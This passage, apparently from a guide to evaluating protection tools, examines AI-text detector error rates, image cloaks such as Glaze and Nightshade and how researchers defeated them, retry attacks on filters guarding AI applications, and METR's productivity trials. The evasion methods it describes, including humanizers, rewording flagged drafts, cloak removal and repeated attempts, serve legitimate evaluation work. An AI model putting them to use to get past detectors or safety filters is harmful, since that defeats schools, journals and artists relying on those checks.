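| 0.02% | 1,000 (10%) | 700 | about 2 | 99.7% |
| 0.02% | 100 (1%) | 70 | about 2 | 97% |

The first two rows describe the same detector. At a college where AI use is rare, most of its flags are false. Fixing this requires a lower false positive rate, because even if the detector caught all the AI text, it would still make 99 false flags alongside 100 correct ones.

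Real base rates are often well above 1%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy that forbids the use of AI. GPTZero, a commercial detector, labelled 9% of the essays from 2023 and 29% of those from 2025 as AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) covers web pages cited by four AI search engines. Pangram, another commercial detector, labelled about 16% of them as AI-generated. With a base rate of 29%, the detector with a 1% false positive rate would be right about 97% of the time. But a teacher who has watched a class write its drafts by hand should assume a much lower base rate.

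An honest student's risk of being falsely flagged depends on the false positive rate and how many essays they hand in, not on the base rate. Over a degree with 40 essays, a 1% false positive rate gives an honest student a 33% chance of at least one false flag, and a 0.02% rate gives a 0.8% chance. These figures assume that errors on different essays are independent. If a detector tends to misread a particular way of writing, the same students will be falsely flagged repeatedly.

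### False flags on human writing

A detector gives each text a score and labels it AI-written if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) therefore suggests that an institution first set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it can accept, and then compare how much AI text each detector catches under that cap.

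Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and on matching passages by four language models. Only Pangram could meet a 0.5% cap on wrongly flagged human passages without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. With the threshold that best separated human from AI text in each genre, GPTZero wrongly flagged 1% or less of human passages in most genres but 2.4% of Amazon reviews, which are short. A free detector built on RoBERTa, an older language model, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. Those thresholds were set on the same passages used to score the detectors, which makes all four products look more accurate than they would on new text.

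Later tests with the sellers' default settings gave similar results for the two leading detectors. Epoch AI, a research institute, ran 495 passages by established writers, all published before ChatGPT existed, through the versions on sale in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai, a third commercial detector, flagged 19, 16 of them fiction.

Zero flags in 495 passages is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, so larger tests are more informative. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. That is the 0.02% in the table, though the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.11%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a newer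 version, Pangram 4, flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

Pangram advertises one mistake per 24,000 documents for this version, according to The Decoder (2026), and two in 20,100 is compatible with that. "Mistake" here evidently means human text flagged as AI, since the figure matches the 0.004% false positive rate that *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI in mathematical writing, quotes from Pangram's technical report. Missed AI text is far more common.

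The rate also depends on which verdict a buyer acts on. Both Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. Isley and colleagues checked the essays applicants submitted before ChatGPT was available to them, so nearly every flag must have been false.

| Share wrongly flagged, by year of application | Essays | Applicants with at least one such essay |
|---|---|---|
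| Pangram, "AI" only | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

An admissions office that rejected everyone with a "mixed" essay would have turned away up to one in eight honest applicants, even though the product's headline error rate is close to zero. Pangram may have improved since then, because the later version in Epoch AI's test labeled no human passages "mixed".

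### Writers whose first language is not English

The best-known evidence of unfair false flags comes from a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran essays by non-native speakers, written for the English test TOEFL, through seven detectors. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes the experiment and links the errors to low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict the wording. People with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictable sentences. When ChatGPT replaced the plain words in the TOEFL essays with fancier ones, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

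*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports the response from Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools. Turnitin said it had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum. That was the vendor's own finding, but Isley and colleagues have since found no evidence of extra false flags for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. These were applicants to a selective master's program, though, and they probably write better English than most learners. Pangram (2026) lists fewer false positives on non-native writing among the improvements in its version 3.3, so the previous version evidently still wrongly flagged some of it.

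Free detectors vary enormously in how often they flag human writing. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 of them on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native researchers, each paired with a version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, one detector flagged none and another flagged all of them. Human editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The study included no native authors for comparison and didn't test the leading commercial products, so it can't establish whether the 2023 gap between native and non-native writers persists. But because detectors differ so much, a school shouldn't assume that either the old finding or a reassuring new one about one product applies to another.

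### AI text that detectors miss

AI-text detectors catch nearly all text that a model writes from a simple request. In Epoch AI's test, each of three products missed at most two of 297 such passages. When the model imitated a writer's style from five samples, the products missed 10% to 18% of passages, and about a quarter or more of those in scientific writing.

Rewriting is even harder to detect. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce PNAS abstracts to their key points and write new abstracts from them. Pangram missed 26.5% of the rewrites in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences, with the life and physical sciences in between. The choice of model mattered even more. Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest in the test. These figures are generous to Pangram because Nakajima and Mizuno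 also counted the verdict "AI-assisted" as a catch.

To find out why, they trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector trained on a company's earlier models usually worked on the next one, but the one trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Detectors did worse on models whose vocabulary differed more from that of the models they were trained on. They could also fail on older models. Detectors trained on OpenAI's latest models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites, so an update that covers new models can make a detector miss text from old ones.

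Combining detectors can increase false positives. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 of their detectors and flagged an abstract if any one did, they caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A teacher who pastes a suspicious essay into one detector after another until one flags it is doing the same thing on a smaller scale.

Sellers know that their accuracy figures go out of date. When Pangram announced version 3.3, it told customers that its detector had recently classified some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human-written. Nakajima and Mizuno tested the version that was the default in September 2026, which Pangram retired at the end of that month. Their miss rates and false positive rate may therefore not hold for Pangram 4.

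The newer version also has gaps. In the study of web content, it caught 71% of the AI-written texts in languages other than English. In *SnapJudge*, it caught only 32% of AI-written mathematical proofs when given text extracted from PDF files. The researchers were promoting a rival detector, but Pangram itself partly discloses this weakness. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the model card for Pangram 4.1 warns of errors from PDF extraction and puts AI translations and reference lists outside the product's scope. A university that checks PDFs of mathematics homework is using the product under conditions the advertised figure doesn't cover.

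When a detector misses AI-written essays, its flags remain nearly as reliable, but a pass becomes much weaker evidence that a person wrote the essay. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 essays are AI rewrites, and the detector misses 45% of them while flagging almost no honest ones. Nearly every flag will be right, yet about 16% of the essays that pass will be AI rewrites. An editor can use such a detector to help decide which papers to examine more closely, but not to certify that a person wrote the rest.

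### Chatbots as detectors

A teacher may not need a specialised product. For years chatbots were poor at judging whether AI had written a text, but the newest general-purpose models do it about as well as Pangram, a specialised detector. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with a single prompt on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts, while Pangram flagged none. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, which has nothing to gain from that comparison.

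Many of these collections are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Desai and colleagues tested for this with 1,000 news articles published after every model's release. Of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% as AI-written. Pangram may have missed some AI-written articles, so the false positive rate on new text is uncertain.

The result also applies only to particular models. In a smaller sample, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model, wrongly flagged about 14% of the texts that people had written from their own ideas. A chatbot's written explanation can also mislead. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date in the text, earlier than the first language models, as proof that a human wrote it. When it used this argument on AI-written texts based on human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. A teacher who pastes an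 essay into any available chatbot with their own prompt can't assume that the published error rate applies.

### When the student used AI for part of the work

According to Nakajima and Mizuno, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram in 2026 to screen submissions to its position paper track and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review. With a false positive rate of 0.02%, the conference could expect no false flags among the remaining authors if they had written without AI. But the rate applies only to people who used no AI, and many writers now work out the argument and write a draft themselves, then have a model improve the English.

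Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* that an honest author who has AI edit a draft runs a greater risk of punishment than a cheat who uses software to get past detectors. They had a Google model refine the prose of 642 published abstracts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–2015, but Pangram flagged 64% of the refined versions and GPTZero 38%. For refined abstracts from 2023–2025, the shares were 80% and 49%. After the researchers put all the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewords text to avoid detection, fewer than 4% remained flagged.

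The warning is fair, but the experiment probably overstates the risk for lighter help, because the prompt asked for better, more human-sounding prose, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. The humanizer result is for Pangram 3.2. According to Pangram's own figures, reported by The Decoder, Pangram 4 catches the AI text in 98.8% of cases across 13 humanizers.

Researchers also disagree, more fundamentally, about what counts as an error. Nakajima and Mizuno had a model rewrite a scientist's abstract and counted a verdict of "human" as a miss, while Karr and colleagues had a model refine one and counted flagging it as AI-written as a danger to an innocent author. In both experiments the ideas were human and the wording was a machine's, so a detector that improved on one measure would probably get worse on the other. More accurate detection can't settle which of them is right, because that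 depends on the rules of the school or journal.

Those rules usually concern what the AI did. For example, a teacher may allow help with grammar but not with the argument. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, tested whether detectors can distinguish between such uses. They recorded every keystroke, prompt and AI suggestion as 99 people wrote, and collected 362 usable texts, about three-quarters of them written with a model. They scored the detectors with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases caught.

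GPTZero scored 0.91 and Pangram 0.93 at finding texts that were mostly AI-written. Dycke and colleagues then tested how well the detectors found sentences that broke a rule allowing AI only for polishing the language. Both scores fell to about 0.25. A free detector that flagged practically every sentence scored 0.57.

So a detector can meet its advertised accuracy figure for recognising a machine's wording and still not show the teacher whether the student did the thinking. Even an accurate detector is ineffective, in the sense used for other safety products, if the school buys it to enforce a rule like this one.

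The newest models may narrow the gap. Desai and colleagues also tested whether these models could identify who had come up with a text's ideas, separately from who had written the prose. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the ideas in 99% of cases where a person had supplied them and a model had done the writing. But it had to judge each text as a whole, and it could not take into account what a particular teacher allowed or which suggestions a student had turned down. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation of the work, with a detector's score as one input at most.

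### Five questions about an accuracy figure

The same five questions apply to any detector, whether it detects AI text, falls or guns. Here they are applied to Workado's accuracy figure, which was useless to the company's customers, and to one of the better figures for Pangram.

| Question | Workado: "98.3% accuracy" | Pangram: 0.02% of human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | The students who built the model, for their own purposes | Nakajima and Mizuno, who don't sell detectors |
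| On what data? | Research abstracts, though customers submitted marketing copy | 5,000 abstracts from one journal, all in English |
| At what threshold? | The ads didn't say | The seller's default setting |
| How old is it? | The model had learned only from ChatGPT, but the ads also named GPT-4, Claude and Bard | September 2026, on a version that Pangram retired the same month |
| Which error is left out? | Both, because "accuracy" merges them | Misses, which ranged from 6.5% to 79.8% depending on the AI model |

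A school can fill some of the gaps itself if it has kept essays from before November 2022 and privacy rules allow it to upload them. Nearly every flag on those essays will be false. If the detector flags none of 300 essays, its false positive rate on that school's students is probably below 1%. Confirming a rate of 0.02% would take about 15,000 essays. To measure misses, teachers would have to generate answers to their own assignments with the AI models their students use now, and repeat the test when those models change.

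## Test protection against someone trying to defeat it

A test on a school's old essays measures how a detector performs on work by people who weren't trying to fool it. A student who knows about the detector can run a draft through it at home, reword whatever it flags and hand in the version that passes. This student is an adaptive opponent, someone who knows about a protection and changes method to defeat it. The detector may be useless on this student's work even if it scored well on the old essays.

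Gun-detection cameras, spam filters and cloaking tools all face opponents who try to defeat them, unlike fall-detection cameras, since nobody falls in a way designed to escape detection. How much an opponent can gain depends largely on who has to commit first. A student who submits an AI-written essay has to fool future detectors as well as current ones, because the school can keep the essay and check it again next year. An artist who posts a cloaked picture has the same problem, because a copier can download it, try every method available today, and keep it until somebody invents a better one.

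### Face cloaking and the opponent who waits

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) developed this argument for photographs of faces in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. They studied Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that people can use to cloak their pictures before posting them. A face-recognition model trained on a person's cloaked pictures should learn the wrong features for that person and then fail to recognise them in an ordinary photo, such as one from a security camera. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times.

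Researchers usually analysed such a tool as a game with one round, in which the user alters the pictures, a company trains a model on them, and the model is tested to see whether it gets the person wrong. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues replaced this with a game of many rounds, in which the company keeps every picture it has collected and can change its training method at any time. The user wins only if the alteration defeats every model the company will ever train, while the company needs only one method that works on the old pictures. It can then ignore newer pictures with better alterations, because faces change slowly.

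They tested the tools on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities, and 20 of the celebrities each took a turn as the user who cloaks every picture. An ordinary model misidentified the cloaked users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people without protection. The tools would look effective in a fixed test, which would include only this result.

The researchers then acted as a company that knew about the tools. They used the tools to cloak other people's pictures and trained a model on the results. The error rate for cloaked users fell to that for the average user. They also trained a model to detect cloaked pictures. It caught 99.8% of them, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked.

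A company that waits for a newer model doesn't need to know that the tools exist. An update to Fawkes in April 2021 made one older model fail every time, but it didn't work against MagFace, a face-recognition model published the month before. LowKey held up better, but it failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that the researchers had adapted to faces. Updating also didn't protect existing users. When half of a person's pictures had the old Fawkes cloak and half the new one, the older model's error rate dropped from 100% to 6%.

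These experiments used tidy collections of pictures and only one cloaked user at a time, and the researchers knew of no face-recognition system built on CLIP. But the argument about who commits first assumes only that companies keep old pictures and that their methods improve. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues considered adding a secret random element to each user's cloak. This might prevent a company from using the public tool to learn the cloak, but it wouldn't stop a company that waits for better methods.

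### How Glaze and Nightshade work

Fawkes came from the laboratory of Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng at the University of Chicago. In 2022, artists began asking them whether it could also protect a drawing style, according to Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*. It couldn't, so they built Glaze and later Nightshade.

Someone who wants to imitate a particular artist usually takes an existing image model and trains it a little further on that artist's pictures, which is called fine-tuning. Twenty pictures can be enough. Glaze interferes with what the model learns from them. Inside an image model, a component called a feature extractor turns each picture into numbers that describe its content and style. Suppose that *x* is a charcoal portrait and Φ(*x*) is its features. Glaze first makes a copy of the portrait in a very different style,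 such as an abstract painting, which can be called *y*. It then looks for a small change δ to the portrait that solves this problem:

make the distance between Φ(*x* + δ) and Φ(*y*) as small as possible, while keeping the visible size of δ below a limit *p*

People still see a charcoal portrait, but its features are close to those of an abstract painting. A model fine-tuned on many such pictures learns to connect the artist's name with the wrong style. A higher *p* strengthens the protection but makes the blemish more visible.

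Nightshade is aimed at companies that train models on pictures scraped from the web. It alters pictures so that those of dogs, for example, teach a model that a dog looks like a cat. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) report in *Nightshade* that fewer than 100 of these pictures could corrupt a leading model's output for one prompt. The number is low because relatively few of the billions of pictures these models train on concern any one subject.

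Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, surveyed 1,156 artists and asked many of them to judge a model's imitations. The artists rated 93.3% of the imitations as failures when the model had learned from cloaked pictures, compared with 4.6% when it had learned from unprotected ones. The researchers went beyond a fixed test by trying several ways to defeat their own cloak, and a smaller group of artists judged that the protection still held more than 85% of the time.

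### What outsiders found

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested whether a copier of ordinary skill could get around the protection tools Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They applied each tool at its strongest setting to the work of ten artists, five historical and five living. They then fine-tuned a model on 18 cloaked pictures by each artist, once without trying to remove the cloak and once with each of four removal methods built mostly from existing software.

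Paid online workers then compared pairs of generated images on the same subject, one from a model trained on cloaked pictures and the other from a model trained on the originals. Five workers judged each pair, once for quality and once for closeness to the artist's style. The image from the model trained on cloaked pictures would get 50% of the votes if the cloak did nothing, and close to none if the cloak worked perfectly.

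When no one tried to remove the protection, images made from Glaze-protected pictures won 30% of the votes, while the Glaze team's own figures imply 10% at most. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning software, which an artist can't control. With the best single removal method, the imitations' share of the votes rose to 40% or more for the median artist with all three tools. A copier can also try all four methods and keep the best image. For most artists, this made the imitations as good as those made from unprotected pictures.

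The result for the best of four tries probably overstates how much protection the copier removed, because the model trained on the originals had only one try per image. Luck would also raise the score if the same votes were used to pick the best method and to score it. If four methods each had a 40% chance of winning each of five independent votes, the best score among them would average about 62%. The single-method figure of about 40% is safer, and it still means most of the protection had gone.

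The workers weren't artists, and most of the artists the researchers approached didn't want to join a study that exposed the tools' weaknesses. Artists might have noticed flaws that the workers missed. But clients who choose a cheap imitation instead of commissioning the artist often aren't experts either.

The makers of Glaze and Mist had tested their tools against removal and reported that the protection survived. Hönig and colleagues defeated it with close variants of the methods that had failed in those tests. Mist's makers had relied on an outdated removal model, and Glaze's makers had missed a combination of tools that differed only slightly from one they had tried. A seller's report that a product withstood attack shows only that those testers failed with those methods in the time they had.

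A buyer learns more from a successful attack than from a failed one, because success sets an upper limit on the effort an opponent needs. Spawning's *We tested Glaze art cloaking* puts the time needed to get past an early version of Glaze at less than an hour, though Spawning runs a rival service that lets artists opt out of AI training. A good adaptive test therefore uses people who know how the product works, have current tools, can change their approach after each failure and, ideally, gain something if they succeed. The seller's own staff usually know the product and have current tools, but gain nothing by defeating it.

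Nightshade has fared no better than Glaze. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that recognises cloaked pictures and removes the cloak. It recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. The University of Cambridge and TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) both mistakenly call this detection rate "accuracy", which matters little here because both error rates are close to zero.

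Cloaks are easy to recognise because they follow regular patterns. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the changes that tools like these make are more orderly than the pictures they cover, and LightShed relies on this. The tools are free, so anyone can produce the examples needed to learn the patterns. The Glaze team keeps its code closed to make this kind of attack harder, but an opponent can learn a lot just by running the program.

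Detecting a cloak wouldn't necessarily harm the artist, because a company that throws out every picture with a Nightshade cloak is doing what the artist wanted. But LightShed also removes the cloak, and someone copying one artist's style has no reason to throw the pictures out.

By 2026, an attacker no longer needed a special program to defeat image protections. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested unmodified general-purpose image models against six protection schemes. These included several invisible watermarks, Mist, and a tool against face deepfakes. The models defeated the protections in all eight case studies. They also outperformed purpose-built attacks, including LightShed, in the four case studies that compared them.

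Pleimling and colleagues then rebuilt two of the protections to resist the attacking model, but it still removed them. A watermark called VINE, which hides its signal in the coarser structure of the picture, seemed more promising, but an edit too slight for most viewers to notice destroyed the signal.

This strongly supports the argument about waiting. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues predicted in 2021 that ordinary progress would undo old cloaks, and five years later models built for other purposes were doing it. More capable models also removed the protections better than weaker ones. The models in the 2026 study are now well over a year old, so a picture cloaked in 2023 probably has less protection today than these results suggest.

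### Is imperfect protection better than none?

The Chicago team has answered its critics several times. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) argued that IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, had little effect on artists who weren't already famous, and so weren't already in the model's training data. Hönig and colleagues tested their own best method for this weakness and didn't find it. The method's success rate was 43.5% for living artists and 42.2% for historical ones.

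The Glaze Project, the team's public name, accepted much of what Hönig and colleagues found and released version 2.1 in response. Hönig and colleagues agree that this version protects against the specific methods they described. The Glaze Project also pointed out that removing the cloak damages the picture, especially faces and textured work. That is probably true for some artists, but the online workers had judged quality separately from style, with very similar results, so the damage can't usually have been bad enough to spoil the imitation for them. Artists also can't check in advance how well Glaze protects their own style.

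The main disagreement was about whether to release such tools at all. The Glaze Project understood its critics to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none. It replied that antivirus programs, firewalls and spam filters are valuable even though they are imperfect, and that artists will update their tools and cloak their pictures again.

The most important difference between cloaks and antivirus software is what an update protects. An updated antivirus program protects the whole computer from then on, including the files already on it, but an updated cloak protects only new uploads, because the artist can't recall copies that other people have already saved. That is why the Fawkes users with a mixture of old and new cloaks were recognisable again.

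Artists have an advantage over people who want to hide their faces, because an artist's style can change. In the Glaze survey, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less worried about the theft of an old style. A cloak that lasts two years may be worth having for someone who expects to paint differently by then. But Hönig and colleagues' best methods used only techniques that existed before the tools came out, so a determined copier may have been able to defeat the cloak from the day it was released.

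The case for Glaze is stronger against careless copiers. When a copier didn't try to remove the cloak, the imitations won 30% of the votes, compared with the 50% expected if the art had been unprotected. So Glaze did make casual imitations worse, though by much less than advertised. Some casual copiers may have given up as a result, but these studies didn't measure that. The advantage is likely to shrink, since removing a cloak now takes little skill.

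According to MediaNama (2024), the Nightshade team wants "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", not to ruin anyone's model. If scraping becomes expensive enough, companies may prefer to pay for licences. This could work even if companies can remove every cloak, as long as removal costs enough. But if screening costs a hundredth of a cent per picture, an invented but plausible price, a company could screen a billion pictures for $100,000. That is unlikely to push a large developer into buying licences.

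Critics mainly object that the tools give a "false sense of security". Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe users who would never have posted their pictures without the tool, and so have less privacy because of it. This seems to happen with art too. Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* names two artists, Autumn Beverly and Kelly McKernan, who gave the tools as a reason for putting their work back online. Taking more risk because one feels protected is called risk compensation, and nobody has counted how many artists have done it.

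Both sides are partly right, because they have different artists in mind. Over 95% of the artists in the Glaze survey post their work online, many to find clients. For them, even a weak cloak may deter a few lazy copiers. The critics' charge applies to artists who would otherwise have kept a picture offline.

### What a free tool costs

Glaze's makers never promised permanent protection. They wrote in their 2023 paper that a future method might defeat any cloak and expose art that artists had already protected. They repeated the warning on Twitter, in emails and on their website, where they call Glaze "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry", and Kotaku included it in an early report. They also say on the site that Glaze does little for styles that a model already knows, such as impressionism. Glaze is free, and its makers say they have no business model.

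Glaze can be ineffective against a determined copier without being a fraud. Fraud requires the seller to know a claim is false or not care whether it is true. The Glaze team published its tests, named its critics and released updates in response.

But the site also lists seven things that a copier might do to a picture, including cropping, compressing and adding noise, and states that "None of those things break Glaze". Hönig and colleagues found that at least one edit on the list weakened the protection considerably. The site names only two known attacks, IMPRESS and the one from 2024, and leaves out LightShed. None of this is evidence that the team lied, but a reader could easily come away too confident. How far a warning elsewhere on the page makes up for that is partly a legal question.

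Free tools can still burden their users. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator interviewed by Scientific American, runs every picture through Nightshade and then Glaze, and says cloaking one image can take hours. Artists can sometimes see the changes to their own pictures, which Zakuga calls a "necessary sacrifice". Artists without a suitable graphics card need an invitation to the web version, and Ars Technica's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what’s next* describes a long backlog of requests for access.

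The time spent on cloaking might also have gone into other protections. An artist could put high-resolution work behind a login page, which keeps out many scrapers but also reduces the audience, or use software that blocks scrapers, which doesn't always stop large operations. If copiers never obtain a picture, its protection doesn't depend on a cloak withstanding future methods.

### Repeated attempts

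Many protections face an opponent who can simply try again. Suppose that a filter stops 99% of forbidden requests, so each try has a 1% chance of getting through. If the tries are independent, all 100 of them fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the other 63% of cases, at least one gets through. In general, if each try succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is:

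1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Chance that one try gets through | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A filter that lets through a tenth as many attacks only forces the opponent to make about ten times as many tries. That seriously hinders someone typing by hand, but hardly matters if a program can run overnight. The seller can limit the number of tries instead. If the filter with a 1% leak locks an account after five tries, the chance of success falls to about 5% per account, but an opponent who opens 20 accounts has 100 tries again.

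Real attempts are rarely independent. A filter may block every version of a request for the same reason, in which case trying again doesn't help. Or the opponent may learn from each refusal and succeed more often than the table shows.

A copier who changes methods can do much better against Glaze than one who repeats the same method. In the Glaze team's own tests, Shan, Cryan and colleagues had a model trained on cloaked pictures generate 100 images for the same prompt, changing only the random starting point. In 4.3% of these 100-image runs, at least one image passed an automatic check that it belonged to the artist's genre. If the tries were independent, about one image in 2,300 would pass, and a copier would need some 1,600 images for an even chance of one success. When artists looked at the images that had passed, they still rated the protection as successful more than 94% of the time.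 Hönig and colleagues removed most of the protection by changing the method.

The same reasoning applies to filters sold to protect AI applications. A 99% block rate means little unless the seller also states how many tries the testers made and whether they could change their approach after each refusal.

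## Compare what users believe with what the tool achieves

A protection tool can fall short even if nobody tries to defeat it, and its users may never notice. SafelyYou sells cameras that detect falls in homes for old people, many of whom have dementia. On its product page, the company quotes the head of a chain of these homes, who credits the technology with helping to "improve outcomes, improve operations, and improve margin". He may be right, but he can't see how his homes would have done without the cameras.

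He could easily be wrong. He may have expected an improvement and so noticed one. He may have bought the cameras after an unusually bad few months, when things would probably have got better anyway. He may also have hired more night staff in the same year. A satisfaction survey only collects more opinions like his. Counting falls before and after the purchase avoids relying on opinion, but the bad months or the extra staff will distort the count just as easily.

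### Developers who thought AI saved them time

Opinions are easier to check in software development, because researchers can time the work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run in the first half of 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

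Earlier studies often counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, which AI can inflate without getting more work done. Here the developers defined each task before the coin toss, so the study only had to measure how long it took.

| Whose figure | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
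| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers thought AI had saved them 24 minutes on a task that takes two hours without it, but it had made them 23 minutes slower. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so its size is uncertain, but the developers' estimate of a speedup is far outside that range.

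The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad judges of their work in general. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which they couldn't observe directly because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the output. Some said the work felt easier, and they may have mistaken ease for speed.

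The result is now out of date. It concerned early-2025 tools and people who knew their projects unusually well, and METR's next trial had a different result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes this second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

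Both estimates are consistent with AI making no difference, but they probably understate how much it helped. Many developers wouldn't join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from joining. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR now thinks AI probably did speed up developers by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

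METR's newest design avoids this problem by letting everyone use AI. The pilot in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, the pilot can't show how either model compares with working without AI.

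Users' estimates have since become much higher. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. They reported a smaller gain in the value of their work, with median estimates between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the published work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

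Nobody has timed these 349 people, so the threefold figure could be roughly right, and subtracting the 2025 error from it would be a guess. But a developer who said in the spring of 2025 that AI saved a fifth of their time was probably wrong, while one who said the same at the end of the year may have been right, and a buyer couldn't have told the two testimonials apart.

### An "AI" label on an ordinary mouse

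A tool can get good reviews even if the advertised feature doesn't exist. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with the same wired office mouse in three rounds, in random order. In one round, the researchers claimed no added feature. In another, they said a machine-learning model was smoothing and speeding up the cursor. In the third, they said a sensor at the student's wrist was adjusting the cursor to signals from the body. Neither system existed, and the researchers staged a small connection error to make the software more believable.

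| Average result | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance, before use (1–7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Wrong clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
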